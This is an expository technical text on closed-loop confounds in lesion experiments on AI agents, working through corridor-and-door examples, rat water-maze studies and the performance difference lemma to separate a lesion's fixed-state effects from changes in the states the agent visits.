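# Closed-loop confounds in lesion experiments on AI agents

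## Lesion experiments on agents and the feedback loop they disturb

In a lesion experiment on an AI agent, a researcher silences part of the agent's trained neural network, runs the agent again, and infers from the change in behaviour what the silenced part did. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of the brain and, if a behavioural deficit follows, assume that the region is involved in producing the behaviour (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*). People who study the inner workings of neural networks also use it, usually calling it ablation. Mechanically, it suits networks much better than brains, because a researcher can switch off one artificial neuron, switch it back on, and repeat the test a thousand times on identical copies.

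Lesion experiments on agents have a difficulty of their own, called the closed-loop confound. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a lesioned agent soon meets situations that the intact agent would not have met. A lower score may be partly due to those situations as well as to the missing part. To state the confound exactly, we first define terms for agents and then for lesions.

### The cycle of observation and action

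In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road or a set of software tools. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything about it that affects what can happen next. The agent receives an observation, which usually covers only part of the state, such as the picture on a screen, and then takes an action. The next state depends on the current state, the action and sometimes chance. The environment usually also returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent then receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

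The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes (and remembers) to its actions. Here that rule is a neural network. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Active Neural Matter*, write the cycle out for AI agents that call software tools, and their three lines serve for other agents too. Let $h_t$ be the history available before decision $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $o_{t+1}$ the observation that follows. Then

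$$a_t \sim \pi(h_t), \quad o_{t+1} \sim q(h_t, a_t), \quad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),$$

where $\sim$ means "drawn from", $\pi$ is the policy and $q$ is the environment's rule of response. The policy supplies an action. The environment supplies an observation that depends on the action. Both go into the history, and the next action depends on that history. The network's output at one step has become part of its input at the next.

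A trajectory is the sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards in one episode. The return is the episode's total reward. Some researchers discount rewards, multiplying each reward $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

One more definition matters a good deal for lesions. The visited-state distribution is how often a given policy reaches each state when it runs in the environment. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen every earlier action, and average over an episode of $T$ steps:

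$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

Imagine a corridor of five cells and an episode that covers five steps. A policy that starts in the first cell and always moves right spends a fifth of its time in each cell. A policy that moves right but turns back whenever it reaches the third cell occupies cells 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3. Its distribution puts one fifth on the first cell, two fifths each on the second and third, and nothing at all on the last two. (A discounted version also exists: *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) gives it as $(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t p(s_t)$, which weights early states more heavily.)

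The distribution gives a compact formula for the return. Ross and colleagues work with costs; with rewards in their place, the expected undiscounted return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = T \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\left[ r_\pi(s) \right],$$

where $r_\pi(s)$ is the average reward for the action that $\pi$ takes in state $s$. The policy appears twice on the right-hand side, once in the rewards for its actions and once in the distribution of states over which the average runs. A lesion changes the policy and can therefore change both. For an agent with memory, $s$ has to include the contents of the memory, since the agent may act differently in the same scene depending on what came before.

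### Making a lesion

A lesion silences or overwrites units, channels, attention heads or features in a trained agent, without retraining it afterward. A unit is a single artificial neuron, and its numerical output is called its activation. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter at different places in an image. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, that carries information from one position in the input to another. "Feature" is the loosest of these terms and usually means a pattern of activity spread over many units.

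The most direct way to make a lesion is to set weights, the learned strengths of the connections, to zero. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) zeroed all the incoming weights of one unit at a time in a small image classifier. Their network had no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), so this amounted to removing the unit. Lesions can also vary in severity. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) deleted each entry of a chosen weight matrix in a language model with probability $s$, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They did not scale up the surviving weights to compensate, because they wanted to damage the model.

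The other approach leaves the weights alone and overwrites activations as the network runs, and the choice of replacement value matters. Researchers can use zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A unit whose activation hovers around 5, for example, may never have output zero during training. Mean replacement substitutes the component's average over a reference set of inputs, and resampling substitutes the value it took on a different, randomly drawn input. Some researchers instead add random noise, which blurs the original value without removing it entirely.

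Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why these choices give different answers. Overwriting a component deletes the information it carried about the current input. It may also insert false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least harm to the network's predictions. They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean replacement. All four methods remove the same information, so most of the harm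 from zeroing in this task came from the inserted zero rather than from the lost information.

With agents, there is an additional problem in choosing the reference set over which the mean is computed. If it consists of observations from the intact agent's own episodes, which is the obvious choice, it may not represent well the observations that the lesioned agent goes on to receive.

A researcher can also overwrite learned weights with fresh random ones. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) reports lesions in which the researchers reinitialised selected neurons while preserving their overall statistics. They did this as the robot controller moved on to learning a new behaviour, so the experiment measures damage and relearning together and is not strictly a lesion study.

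The ban on retraining is there because retraining can hide the effect of a lesion. In a second experiment, Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, a larger image classifier, and then trained the damaged network further. A single round of this training undid most of the loss in accuracy, even where they had removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer. A network that has had a chance to adapt provides evidence about what the remaining parts can learn to do, but much less about what the missing part did before.

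Training-time ablation removes a component or input before or during training, so that the agent learns without it. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, report two examples from ForageWorld, a simulated landscape in which an agent has to find food and water and avoid predators. Agents without memory did badly and did not survive for long. Agents trained with an extra objective of tracking their own position did better in the largest arenas than agents trained without it. These comparisons show what helps an agent learn the task. An agent trained without memory has all of its training to learn other ways of doing the task, whereas an agent that loses its memory after training still has a policy that relies on it. Machine-learning papers call both procedures "ablation", which is a good reason to prefer "lesion" for removal after training.

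### From damage to function

The classical lesion inference runs as follows:

1. The researcher silenced part P of the network.
2. Behaviour X got worse.
3. So P contributes to X.

Geiger and colleagues note that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses something but leave open how. Roll and colleagues are more cautious, and treat the effects of a lesion as a controlled stress test of the model, which does not necessarily reveal the component's normal function in isolation.

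Even the modest conclusion requires more than the two premises. It also requires the unstated assumption that nothing else relevant to X differed between the two tests. This assumption can fail because of spoofing, since the replacement value may itself do harm, or because the damaged and intact networks were given different tests.

The second kind of failure does not arise in an image classifier, because its answer for one image does not affect which image comes next. Meyes and colleagues lesioned a small network that reads handwritten digits. Before the damage, it correctly classified 94.64% of a standard set of 10,000 test images, and they ran the same images through it again after each lesion. Removing unit 12 of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network misread most of the 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing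 unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Since the images were the same throughout, the researchers could pick out the individual images that only the intact network had read correctly, and the smaller number that only the damaged network had.

An agent is tested on the situations it meets while acting rather than on a file of test cases, and its own actions help produce those situations. Ross and colleagues describe the same feature in training, where a policy whose outputs influence its later inputs breaks the ordinary statistical learning assumption that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. A damaged agent and its intact twin may start an episode in the same state, but once their actions differ, those actions begin to produce a different set of test situations for each agent.

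Free-running language models fall somewhere in between. Roll and colleagues gave every lesioned model the same 20 prompts, so the tests began alike. But a language model takes its own earlier words as input as it continues a reply, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for the rest.

### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

Zrenner, Belardinelli and colleagues (2016), in *Closed-Loop Neuroscience and Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, call an experiment closed-loop when the brain's output affects its future input, as it ordinarily does when an animal moves about in the world. The traditional laboratory experiment is open-loop, because the investigator chooses the stimuli beforehand and records responses that don't change what comes next. A test of an AI agent is likewise closed-loop if the agent's actions determine its later observations, and open-loop if the experimenter fixes those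 observations in advance.

Research on self-driving cars routinely uses both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, a driving system receives a recording of a human drive and proposes a path at each moment, and the evaluator measures how far the proposal lies from the path that the human took. The next frame comes from the recording regardless of what the system proposed. In a closed-loop test, the system steers a car in a simulator, and its steering affects what it encounters next. According to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the main difference is that the open-loop test scores a system on the states that the human driver reached, while the closed-loop test scores it on the states that it reaches itself. A system can therefore stay close to the recorded path in an open-loop test and still be unable to recover from its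 own small swerve in a closed-loop test. Open-loop scores that take safety into account seem to track closed-loop results better than plain distance from the recorded path does, but Guan and colleagues report that the two kinds of test still rank some systems differently.

Both kinds have drawbacks. Chen and Yu observe that fixing the sequence of inputs in advance would suppress the adaptation that a closed-loop test is meant to examine. But letting the sequence vary loses the shared test cases that made the classifier's lesions easy to compare.

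"Open loop" has a second meaning in the literature on AI agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for an agent that receives one initial observation and then carries out a predetermined series of actions without observing the results. In an open-loop test of a lesion, it is the observations that are predetermined, and the network produces a new response to each one.

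### What a return leaves out

Researchers who lesion agents in closed loop often report little beyond the change in return. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports that silencing one neuron of an agent that plays the video game Pong lowers its score from +19.4 to +7.4. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the damaged agent was still winning on average. But a return is a sum over the whole episode, so very different episodes can have the same return. The 12-point drop could come from a paddle that is slightly out of place on every shot, or from near-perfect play that collapses whenever the ball comes in at a steep angle. These two faults would suggest different functions for the neuron.

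Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a general case against relying on reward. In a simple game with only one good strategy, they argue, a high score is a fair guide to what an agent can do, but in a complex environment many strategies earn similar rewards. Their foraging agents began each episode by looping out from the starting point and back to explore, and later moved mostly between food patches they had already found. The reward curves did not show this pattern, which the researchers found by cutting trajectories tens of thousands of steps long into segments and examining the paths.

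## How a lesion changes what the agent meets

Suppose the Pong agent with one silenced neuron moves its paddle up a notch when the intact agent would have held still. The network's next input is a picture of the screen with the paddle in a different place. Units that the researcher never touched respond to that picture with activations they would not have produced in the intact agent's game, and the next action depends on those activations. A moment later the ball comes off the edge of the paddle instead of the middle, and the opponent sends back a steeper shot than the agent usually faces.

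An altered action changes the state of the environment, which changes the agent's next observation, the activity of its undamaged units and its next action, and the cycle repeats. The change in undamaged units is easy to misread because a lesion also affects them directly. Any unit that receives signals from the silenced part gets different input. But in a network that keeps no memory and passes signals only forward, from input to output, this direct effect reaches only the later layers. If a researcher silences a unit in the third layer of such a network and finds that a unit in the first layer is less active during play, the change must have come through the environment. The first-layer unit still responds to any given picture as it did before, but it is now receiving different pictures.

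### The first altered action

Two episodes can differ without any lesion, since chance will usually send two runs of the same intact agent in different directions. To isolate the lesion, imagine giving both agents the same luck. The cycle of action and observation from the previous section then becomes

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, u_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = q(h_t, a_t, v_t),$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the random numbers that settle the agent's choice and the environment's response. Once these are fixed, nothing else is left to chance.

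Call the intact policy $\pi_I$ and the lesioned one $\pi_L$. Both begin with the same history $h_0$ and receive the same random numbers. If they choose the same first action, the environment returns the same observation to both, and they enter the next step with the same history. The same reasoning applies at that step, and at every step after it for as long as the actions agree. So the two episodes are identical until step

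$$\tau = \min\{\, t : \pi_L(h_t, u_t) \neq \pi_I(h_t, u_t) \,\},$$

where $h_t$ is the history from the intact agent's episode. If there is no such step, the episodes are identical to the end and the returns are equal.

The feedback loop therefore cannot create a lesion effect by itself. Any difference in return starts with at least one decision that the lesioned network made differently in a situation that the intact agent met. For the same reason, if a lesion destroys only the agent's ability to back out of dead ends, and the intact agent never enters one, the lesioned agent will never enter one either, and its score will not change.

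When a policy chooses actions at random, a lesion usually shifts their probabilities. If it lowers the probability of turning left from 0.6 to 0.5, and the intact and lesioned agents use the same random number to choose between left and right, their choices differ only when that number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, one time in ten. Even rare differences add up over a long episode. If a lesion alters one decision in a hundred, independently at each step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an altered action is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. For 300 steps it is about 0.05. These figures somewhat overstate how fast the agents' paths separate, because some altered actions have no consequences, such as pushing the paddle upward when it is already at the top of the screen.

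Memory complicates the argument. The equations assume that the lesion cannot corrupt the record of past events, which is reasonable for a language-model agent that works from a written transcript. Many game-playing agents instead carry a summary of the past in recurrent units, whose output feeds back into the network at the next step. A lesion can corrupt this summary long before it changes any action. For example, an agent that takes a wrong turn at step 50 may have failed to store a cue at step 10. The environment still cannot diverge before the first altered action, because it responds only to actions.

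A drop in the score larger than chance would produce is therefore good evidence that the lesion changed something the intact agent relied on. The experimenter still has to find out which function the agent lost and where in the episode the loss occurred.

### What the confound consists of

The total effect of a lesion is the difference in outcome between the intact and lesioned agents, each running in closed loop. The fixed-state effect is the difference in action between the two networks when both have the same state and memory. The total effect mixes fixed-state effects with the consequences of meeting different states, and this mixing is the closed-loop confound. A researcher who takes the total effect as a measure of one function may therefore attribute losses to that function that had another cause. A drop in one behaviour, such as the number of doors the agent opens, can be misread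 in the same way.

Formulas can divide the total effect between actions and states, but a small example needs only multiplication. An agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where it has to turn the correct way to reach a door. The episode counts as a success if the agent then opens the door. The intact agent turns correctly with probability 0.95 and, once at the door, opens it with probability 0.90. Lesion A damages only turning, and Lesion B damages only opening.

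| Agent | Turns correctly | Opens the door once there | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Lesion A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Lesion B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of the network handles door opening and counts the doors opened in 1,000 episodes. The expected count is 855 for the intact agent, 180 after lesion A and 190 after lesion B. Lesion A left the skill of opening doors unchanged, but by the classical lesion inference both silenced parts contribute to door opening, and the part silenced in lesion A looks, if anything, slightly more important.

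With 1,000 episodes per lesion, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 17, so a gap of 10 means little. With a million episodes, the researcher could confirm that lesion A reduces the number of doors opened more than lesion B does, but this would not show which lesion damaged the agent's ability to open doors.

The drop after lesion A is real, and it is the right number for someone who only needs to know whether the agent still works. But it is a mistake to call it a loss of door opening. The agent's first altered action correctly distinguishes the two lesions, since it occurs at the junction after lesion A and at the door after lesion B.

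### Scoring only the episodes that reach the door

An obvious fix is to compute the opening rate only among episodes that reach the door. This works in the example above, where the rate is 0.90 after lesion A, the same as for the intact agent, and 0.20 after lesion B.

It works because every door was equally hard to open. Suppose instead that half the episodes have an easy door, which the agent always opens, and half have a hard door, which it opens with probability 0.8. The intact agent reaches both kinds equally often, so its opening rate is still 0.90. Suppose also that the hard doors lie beyond dimly lit junctions, and that lesion A mostly damages the agent's ability to find its way in poor light. It now reaches easy doors with probability 0.35 and hard doors with probability 0.05. Its overall chance of reaching a door is 0.20, as before. But its opening rate among arrivals is

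$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.35 \times 1.0 \; + \; 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.35 \; + \; 0.5 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.195}{0.20} = 0.975.$$

The lesion leaves the agent's skill with each kind of door unchanged. The agent appears to have become better at opening doors because seven of every eight doors it reaches are now easy ones. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the silenced part normally interferes with opening.

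The bias can go the other way. If the lesioned agent reached easy doors with probability 0.05 and hard doors with probability 0.35, the rate among arrivals would be 0.825, which looks like mild damage to opening. Worse, selection can hide a real loss. With the original arrival rates, if the lesion also cuts the agent's success with hard doors from 0.8 to 0.2, the rate among arrivals is $(0.175 + 0.005)/0.20 = 0.90$, the same as for the intact agent.

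Statisticians call the general problem conditioning on a consequence of the treatment. The lesion affects whether the agent reaches the door, so the episodes in which it gets there after the lesion are no longer a fair sample of those in which it got there before. The researcher therefore ends up comparing the two agents on different sets of doors instead of the same doors, as intended.

If the researcher knows which doors are hard, scoring the two kinds separately removes the bias. It gives opening rates of 1.0 and 0.8 for both agents in the first version of the example, and reveals the loss in the version with hidden damage. But the researcher has to record every feature that affects both the chance of arriving and the chance of opening. For agents that list can be long, and might include the time left in the episode, the angle of approach, what the agent is carrying and what it has stored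 in memory. Separate scoring also leaves fewer attempts in each group. Of 1,000 episodes after lesion A, only about 25 reach a hard door, and an opening rate estimated from 25 attempts has a standard error of about 0.08. Putting both agents in front of the same doors is more dependable, and the experimental controls for this confound are based on that idea.

### Other ways in which a lesion can mislead

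Three other problems can produce similar-looking results. They also occur in networks that never act on anything, such as image classifiers, so controlling the feedback loop does not remove them.

In the first case, the lesion pushes internal activations outside their normal range. The spoofing that Li and Janson measured can do this even on a single fixed input. In a closed loop, a lesioned agent's activations may also be abnormal because it has wandered into a corner it never saw in training. To separate the two causes, a researcher can give the intact network the same picture and the same memory. If its activations are abnormal too, the unfamiliar situation is at least part of the explanation.

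Redundancy can also produce a null result. If two units both carry the signal for turning left, silencing either one may have no effect, and the researcher has to silence both to see what they do. A null result is then weak evidence that a unit normally plays no part in turning. The null result in the dead-end example has a different cause, because the lesion destroys the skill but the test never requires it. Starting the agent in a dead end would reveal that damage, but no starting place is guaranteed to reveal the role of a unit with a perfect backup.

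Relearning after damage is the easiest of the three to rule out in AI agents, since the researcher can freeze the weights. But freezing the weights does not remove the feedback loop, and an agent with memory can still change its behaviour during an episode in response to what has just happened.

### A precedent in the water maze

Neuroscientists encountered a version of this confound while studying how rats learn places. The Morris water maze is a round pool of opaque water with a small platform hidden just under the surface. *A Specific Role of Hippocampal NMDA Receptors and Arc Protein* (Bye and McDonald, 2019) describes a pool 127 cm across, with a platform that took up about 1% of the area. Over repeated trials, rats learn to swim to the platform from different starting points, using landmarks around the room. Researchers usually measure how long a rat takes to reach it. They also remove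 the platform and measure how much time the rat spends searching the quarter of the pool where it used to be.

The dispute was about NMDA receptors, proteins on neurons that respond to the chemical messenger glutamate. At many connections in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, these receptors are necessary for long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of the connection. Many researchers thought the brain used LTP to store memories of places. If so, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors should stop rats from learning where the platform is.

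In 1986 Richard Morris and collaborators reported this result with the blocking drug AP5. According to *The 1980s*, a history of discoveries about these receptors, the treated rats took much longer than the controls to learn the platform's location over five days and spent much less time in the correct quarter. Oxford University Press' *Experimental Panel 16.2* (2021) lists 20 control rats and 10 treated rats. The treated rats had no deficit on a visual discrimination test, which suggested that the drug had impaired spatial learning in particular.

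In the terms used here for AI agents, these experiments resemble training-time ablations more than lesions, because the rats were drugged while they learned. The feedback loop still operates, and it now also affects what the rat learns, because the rat's actions determine what experience it has to learn from.

To do well in the water maze, a rat must leave the wall, search open water, climb onto the platform and stay there, as well as remember where the platform is. In *Detailed Behavioral Analysis of Water Maze Acquisition under Systemic NMDA or Muscarinic Antagonism*, Saucier and colleagues (1996) gave rats either NPC17742, which blocks NMDA receptors, or scopolamine, which blocks muscarinic receptors. Under both drugs, rats new to the maze were hyperactive, swam along the wall, and swam over the platform or deflected off it. These disturbances accompanied poor learning scores, even in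 a version of the task where the rats could see the platform. A rat that keeps circling the wall or slides off the platform has fewer chances to learn where the platform is, so it could score poorly on place learning even if its ability to store places were intact.

One way to test this explanation is to teach the rats the routine before giving them the drug. Saucier and Cain (1995), in *Spatial Learning without NMDA Receptor-Dependent Long-Term Potentiation*, used non-spatial pretraining to teach rats the general requirements of the task. Researchers can do this by drawing curtains around the pool to hide the landmarks, or by moving the platform between trials so that there is no fixed place to learn. The drug NPC17742 then completely blocked LTP in the dentate gyrus, one part of the hippocampus, but the pretrained rats still learned the platform's location normally. Saucier and Cain concluded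 only that this form of LTP was not required for normal learning in the water maze, though it might still contribute.

A second pretraining study in the same issue of *Nature* complicates this account. In *Distinct components of spatial learning revealed by prior training*, Bannerman, Good and colleagues (1995) used implanted pumps to deliver AP5 continuously into the fluid-filled cavities of rats' brains. Training the rats beforehand in a different water maze almost completely prevented the deficit, but non-spatial pretraining did not. Learning the second maze still depended on the hippocampus, so the pretrained rats had not simply learned to manage without it.

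The two studies therefore suggest different explanations of what the untrained rats were missing. Saucier and Cain's result fits the view that the rats had trouble with the routine. If that were the whole explanation, non-spatial pretraining should have helped Bannerman's rats too. Bannerman and colleagues concluded that the maze probably involves several cognitive processes, and that NMDA receptors may be necessary for some part of spatial learning but not for storing the layout of a particular environment. Both results count against the simple reading of the 1986 experiment, that a poor maze score meant a failure to store the place.

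Later experiments have made it harder to attribute poor learning under AP5 to clumsy swimming alone. *Upstairs/downstairs revisited* (2013) compared several concentrations of AP5, infused directly into the hippocampus during eight days of training with four trials a day. Rats without pretraining learned poorly even at the lowest concentration, although sensorimotor abnormalities appeared only at the highest. Rats that had already learned a maze in another laboratory learned normally at the lowest concentration but had a deficit at higher ones. The drug blocked LTP in the dentate gyrus at every concentration, so that block alone cannot explain why only the pretrained rats learned normally at the lowest one.

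Bye and McDonald found that the effect of blocking NMDA receptors also depends on whether the room is familiar. They trained rats to find a platform, infused a different NMDA blocker into the hippocampus, and gave the rats 16 trials within two hours with the platform in a new place. When the room stayed the same, the drugged rats learned the new location. In a test immediately afterward, the six drugged rats spent 36.1% of their time in the correct quarter, compared with 42% for seven controls, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the drugged rats did not retain the new location. In an unfamiliar room, the drug impaired even the rapid learning. Those rats already knew how to search for a platform and climb onto it, so unfamiliarity with the routine does not explain their failure well. Bye and McDonald take the result as evidence that the receptors help the brain learn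 a new environment.

The closest parallel to the junction and the door is a mouse study, *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition* (Taylor, Bus and colleagues, 2014). The mice had a genetic change that removes NMDA receptors from two regions of the hippocampus. They swam in a pool with two identical floating beacons, one marking the platform and the other a decoy, and had to choose between them using the beacons' positions in the room. In an earlier experiment with varied starting points, the altered mice had made more wrong choices than normal mice, but the extra errors came on trials that began near the decoy. Without that detail, the errors would look like a failure of spatial memory.

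So the researchers controlled the starting point. They trained 11 altered mice and 10 normal ones for ten days, always starting them equally far from both beacons, and the two groups learned equally well. When they removed the beacons and the platform, both groups searched the correct quarter to the same extent. When they then started the mice close to the decoy, the altered mice chose it first more often than the normal mice did. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the altered mice knew where the platform was but had trouble holding back from the nearest beacon.

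The statistical evidence for that last difference is modest, since it rests on 16 trials per mouse and only just passes the conventional threshold for significance. Novelty might also explain the difference. These mice had never started beside the decoy before, and the altered ones had taken unusually long routes in their first two pretraining trials, which Taylor and colleagues thought might be an abnormal response to novelty. Novelty is a less convincing explanation for the earlier experiment, because starts near the decoy had been part of that task throughout and the errors still occurred on those starts.

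## Dividing a lesion's effect between actions and states

The corridor agent makes only two decisions, so it is easy to see which one a lesion has spoiled. An agent that plays a video game may make thousands in an episode, and a lesion may change many slightly and a few drastically. A result from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, lets a researcher divide the lost return exactly among these decisions. However, there is more than one exact division, and two of them can give opposite impressions of what the lesion did.

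### The two effects in symbols

In terms of expected return, the total effect is

$$\Delta J = J(\pi_L) - J(\pi_I).$$

A negative number is a loss. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then the fixed-state effect is

$$\delta(a \mid s) = \pi_L(a \mid s) - \pi_I(a \mid s).$$

Each state has one such number per action, and the numbers sum to zero, because any probability that the lesion takes from one action goes to the others. For a single figure per state, add up their absolute values and halve the result:

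$$D(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\delta(a \mid s)|.$$

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. For the earlier lesion that lowered the probability of turning left from 0.6 to 0.5, $D(s)$ is 0.1, which is how often the two agents' choices differed.

As before, $s$ includes the contents of the agent's memory. If the lesion affects what the agent stores, the memory it writes must count as part of its action. Otherwise the lesion would change the rule that produces the next state, and the mathematics below requires that rule to be the same for both agents.

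$D(s)$ measures how much the lesion changed the agent's choices in a state, but not whether the change mattered. To connect altered actions to lost return, a researcher also needs to know how much the choice of action in each state affects return.

### Value and advantage

The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from that state until the end of the episode. The action value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and $\pi$ makes every decision after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

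$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s).$$

An action with a positive advantage is better than what the policy does on average in that state. Since $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own choices, the advantages of a policy's own actions average out to zero in every state. (In an episode of fixed length, the state also has to include the number of steps left, because the same position is worth less when time is running out.)

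In the corridor, success counts as a reward of 1 and everything else as 0. The intact agent turns correctly with probability 0.95 and opens the door with probability 0.90, so its value is 0.855 at the junction and 0.90 at the door. The four possible events have these advantages:

| Place | What the agent does | Chance of success if the intact agent then takes over | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Turns correctly | 0.90 | +0.045 |
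| Junction | Turns the wrong way | 0 | −0.855 |
| Door | Opens it | 1 | +0.10 |
| Door | Fails to open it | 0 | −0.90 |

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know when a change to a policy during training would improve it. One of their tools, now known as the performance difference lemma, works for any two policies in the same environment, so it also covers an agent before and after a lesion. (*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the idea to Howard in 1960 as well.) Kakade and Langford used discounted rewards. For an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, the lemma is

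$$J(\pi_L) - J(\pi_I) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_{\pi_L}^t,\; a_t \sim \pi_L}\left[ A_{\pi_I}(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

The change in return equals the sum of the intact policy's advantages for the actions the lesioned agent takes in its own episodes. Chess programs review finished games in a similar way, evaluating the position before and after each move and attributing any drop to that move.

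The proof takes only a few lines. By definition, the advantage of an action is the reward it brings plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the present one:

$$A_{\pi_I}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_t + V_{\pi_I}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t \right] - V_{\pi_I}(s_t).$$

Add this up over an episode of the lesioned agent. The value of the second state appears once with a plus sign, from step 1, and once with a minus sign, from step 2, so it cancels. The same happens to every state except the first and the last, which leaves

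$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\pi_I}(s_{T+1})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\pi_I}(s_1)\right].$$

The first term is the lesioned agent's return. The second is zero because the episode is over. The third is the intact agent's return, since both agents start from the same states.

We can also interpret the lemma using a series of hybrid agents. In hybrid $k$, the lesioned network makes the first $k$ decisions and the intact network makes the rest. Hybrid 0 is the intact agent and hybrid $T$ is the fully lesioned one. The lemma's term for step $t$ is the difference in return between hybrid $t$ and hybrid $t-1$, so the sum adds up the changes in return as the lesion is extended one decision at a time from the start of the episode.

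The fixed-state effect appears when we write out the average over actions. Because the intact policy's own advantages average to zero, the lemma becomes

$$J(\pi_L) - J(\pi_I) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_s d_{\pi_L}^t(s) \sum_a \delta(a \mid s)\, Q_{\pi_I}(s,a).$$

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives this version with the opposite sign. A state contributes to the loss only if the lesioned agent visits it, acts differently there from the intact agent, and picks actions with a different value.

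A poor state therefore adds no loss of its own if the agent then acts as the intact agent would. Suppose a lesioned agent takes a wrong turn into a swamp and loses 50 points while wading out exactly as the intact agent would. All 50 points are attributed to the wrong turn, because the intact agent would also have lost them if someone had dropped it in the swamp. If the lesioned agent wades out clumsily and loses 70 points, 50 are attributed to the wrong turn and 20 to the clumsy wading.

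### The junction and the door again

Lesion A lowers the probability of a correct turn to 0.20. Using the advantages in the table, the average at the junction is

$$0.20 \times 0.045 - 0.80 \times 0.855 = -0.675.$$

The agent behaves normally at the door, so the average there is zero. The junction accounts for the whole loss of 0.675, from 0.855 to 0.18.

Lesion B does not affect turning, but it lowers the probability of opening the door to 0.20. The average at the door is $0.20 \times 0.10 - 0.80 \times 0.90 = -0.70$. The agent reaches the door in 95% of episodes, so the loss is $0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.665$, all of it at the door. The agent opened almost the same number of doors after each lesion, but the lemma shows that the two losses occur in different places.

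Now suppose one lesion damages both skills. The agent succeeds with probability $0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.04$, a loss of 0.815. The junction again accounts for 0.675 of this. The door accounts for only $0.20 \times 0.70 = 0.14$, because the agent rarely reaches it.

### Weighting by the intact agent's visits

A researcher may skip running the lesioned agent because recordings of the intact agent are often already available. The researcher can easily feed the recorded observations to the lesioned network, compare its choices with the intact agent's, and weight each difference by how much the choice matters. This amounts to replacing $d_{\pi_L}^t$ in the lemma with $d_{\pi_I}^t$.

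For lesions A and B separately, the replacement makes no difference here. For the double lesion it gives

$$0.675 + 0.95 \times 0.70 = 1.34,$$

which is more than the intact agent's whole success rate. Taken literally, the damaged agent would succeed in −48.5% of episodes. The mistake is to count many failures twice. An episode that the agent has lost at the junction cannot be lost again at the door, but the intact agent's recordings contain a door in nearly every episode. The excess of 0.525 is the fall in the chance of reaching the door, 0.75, times the loss at the door, 0.70.

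The approximation is much better for mild lesions. Suppose that at each decision the agent uses its damaged policy with probability $\alpha$ and its intact policy otherwise. The true loss is then $1.34\alpha - 0.525\alpha^2$, while the estimate from intact visits is $1.34\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate is about 4% too high, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is 64% too high.

Kakade and Langford found the same pattern for policies in general. Their training method, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small proportion $\alpha$ of a new policy into the old one. They proved that, for small $\alpha$, the error from using the old policy's state visits grows at most with $\alpha^2$. The argument resembles the one about the first altered action. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, the agent has not yet used the new policy after $t$ steps, and until it does, it meets the states it would meet under the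 old policy.

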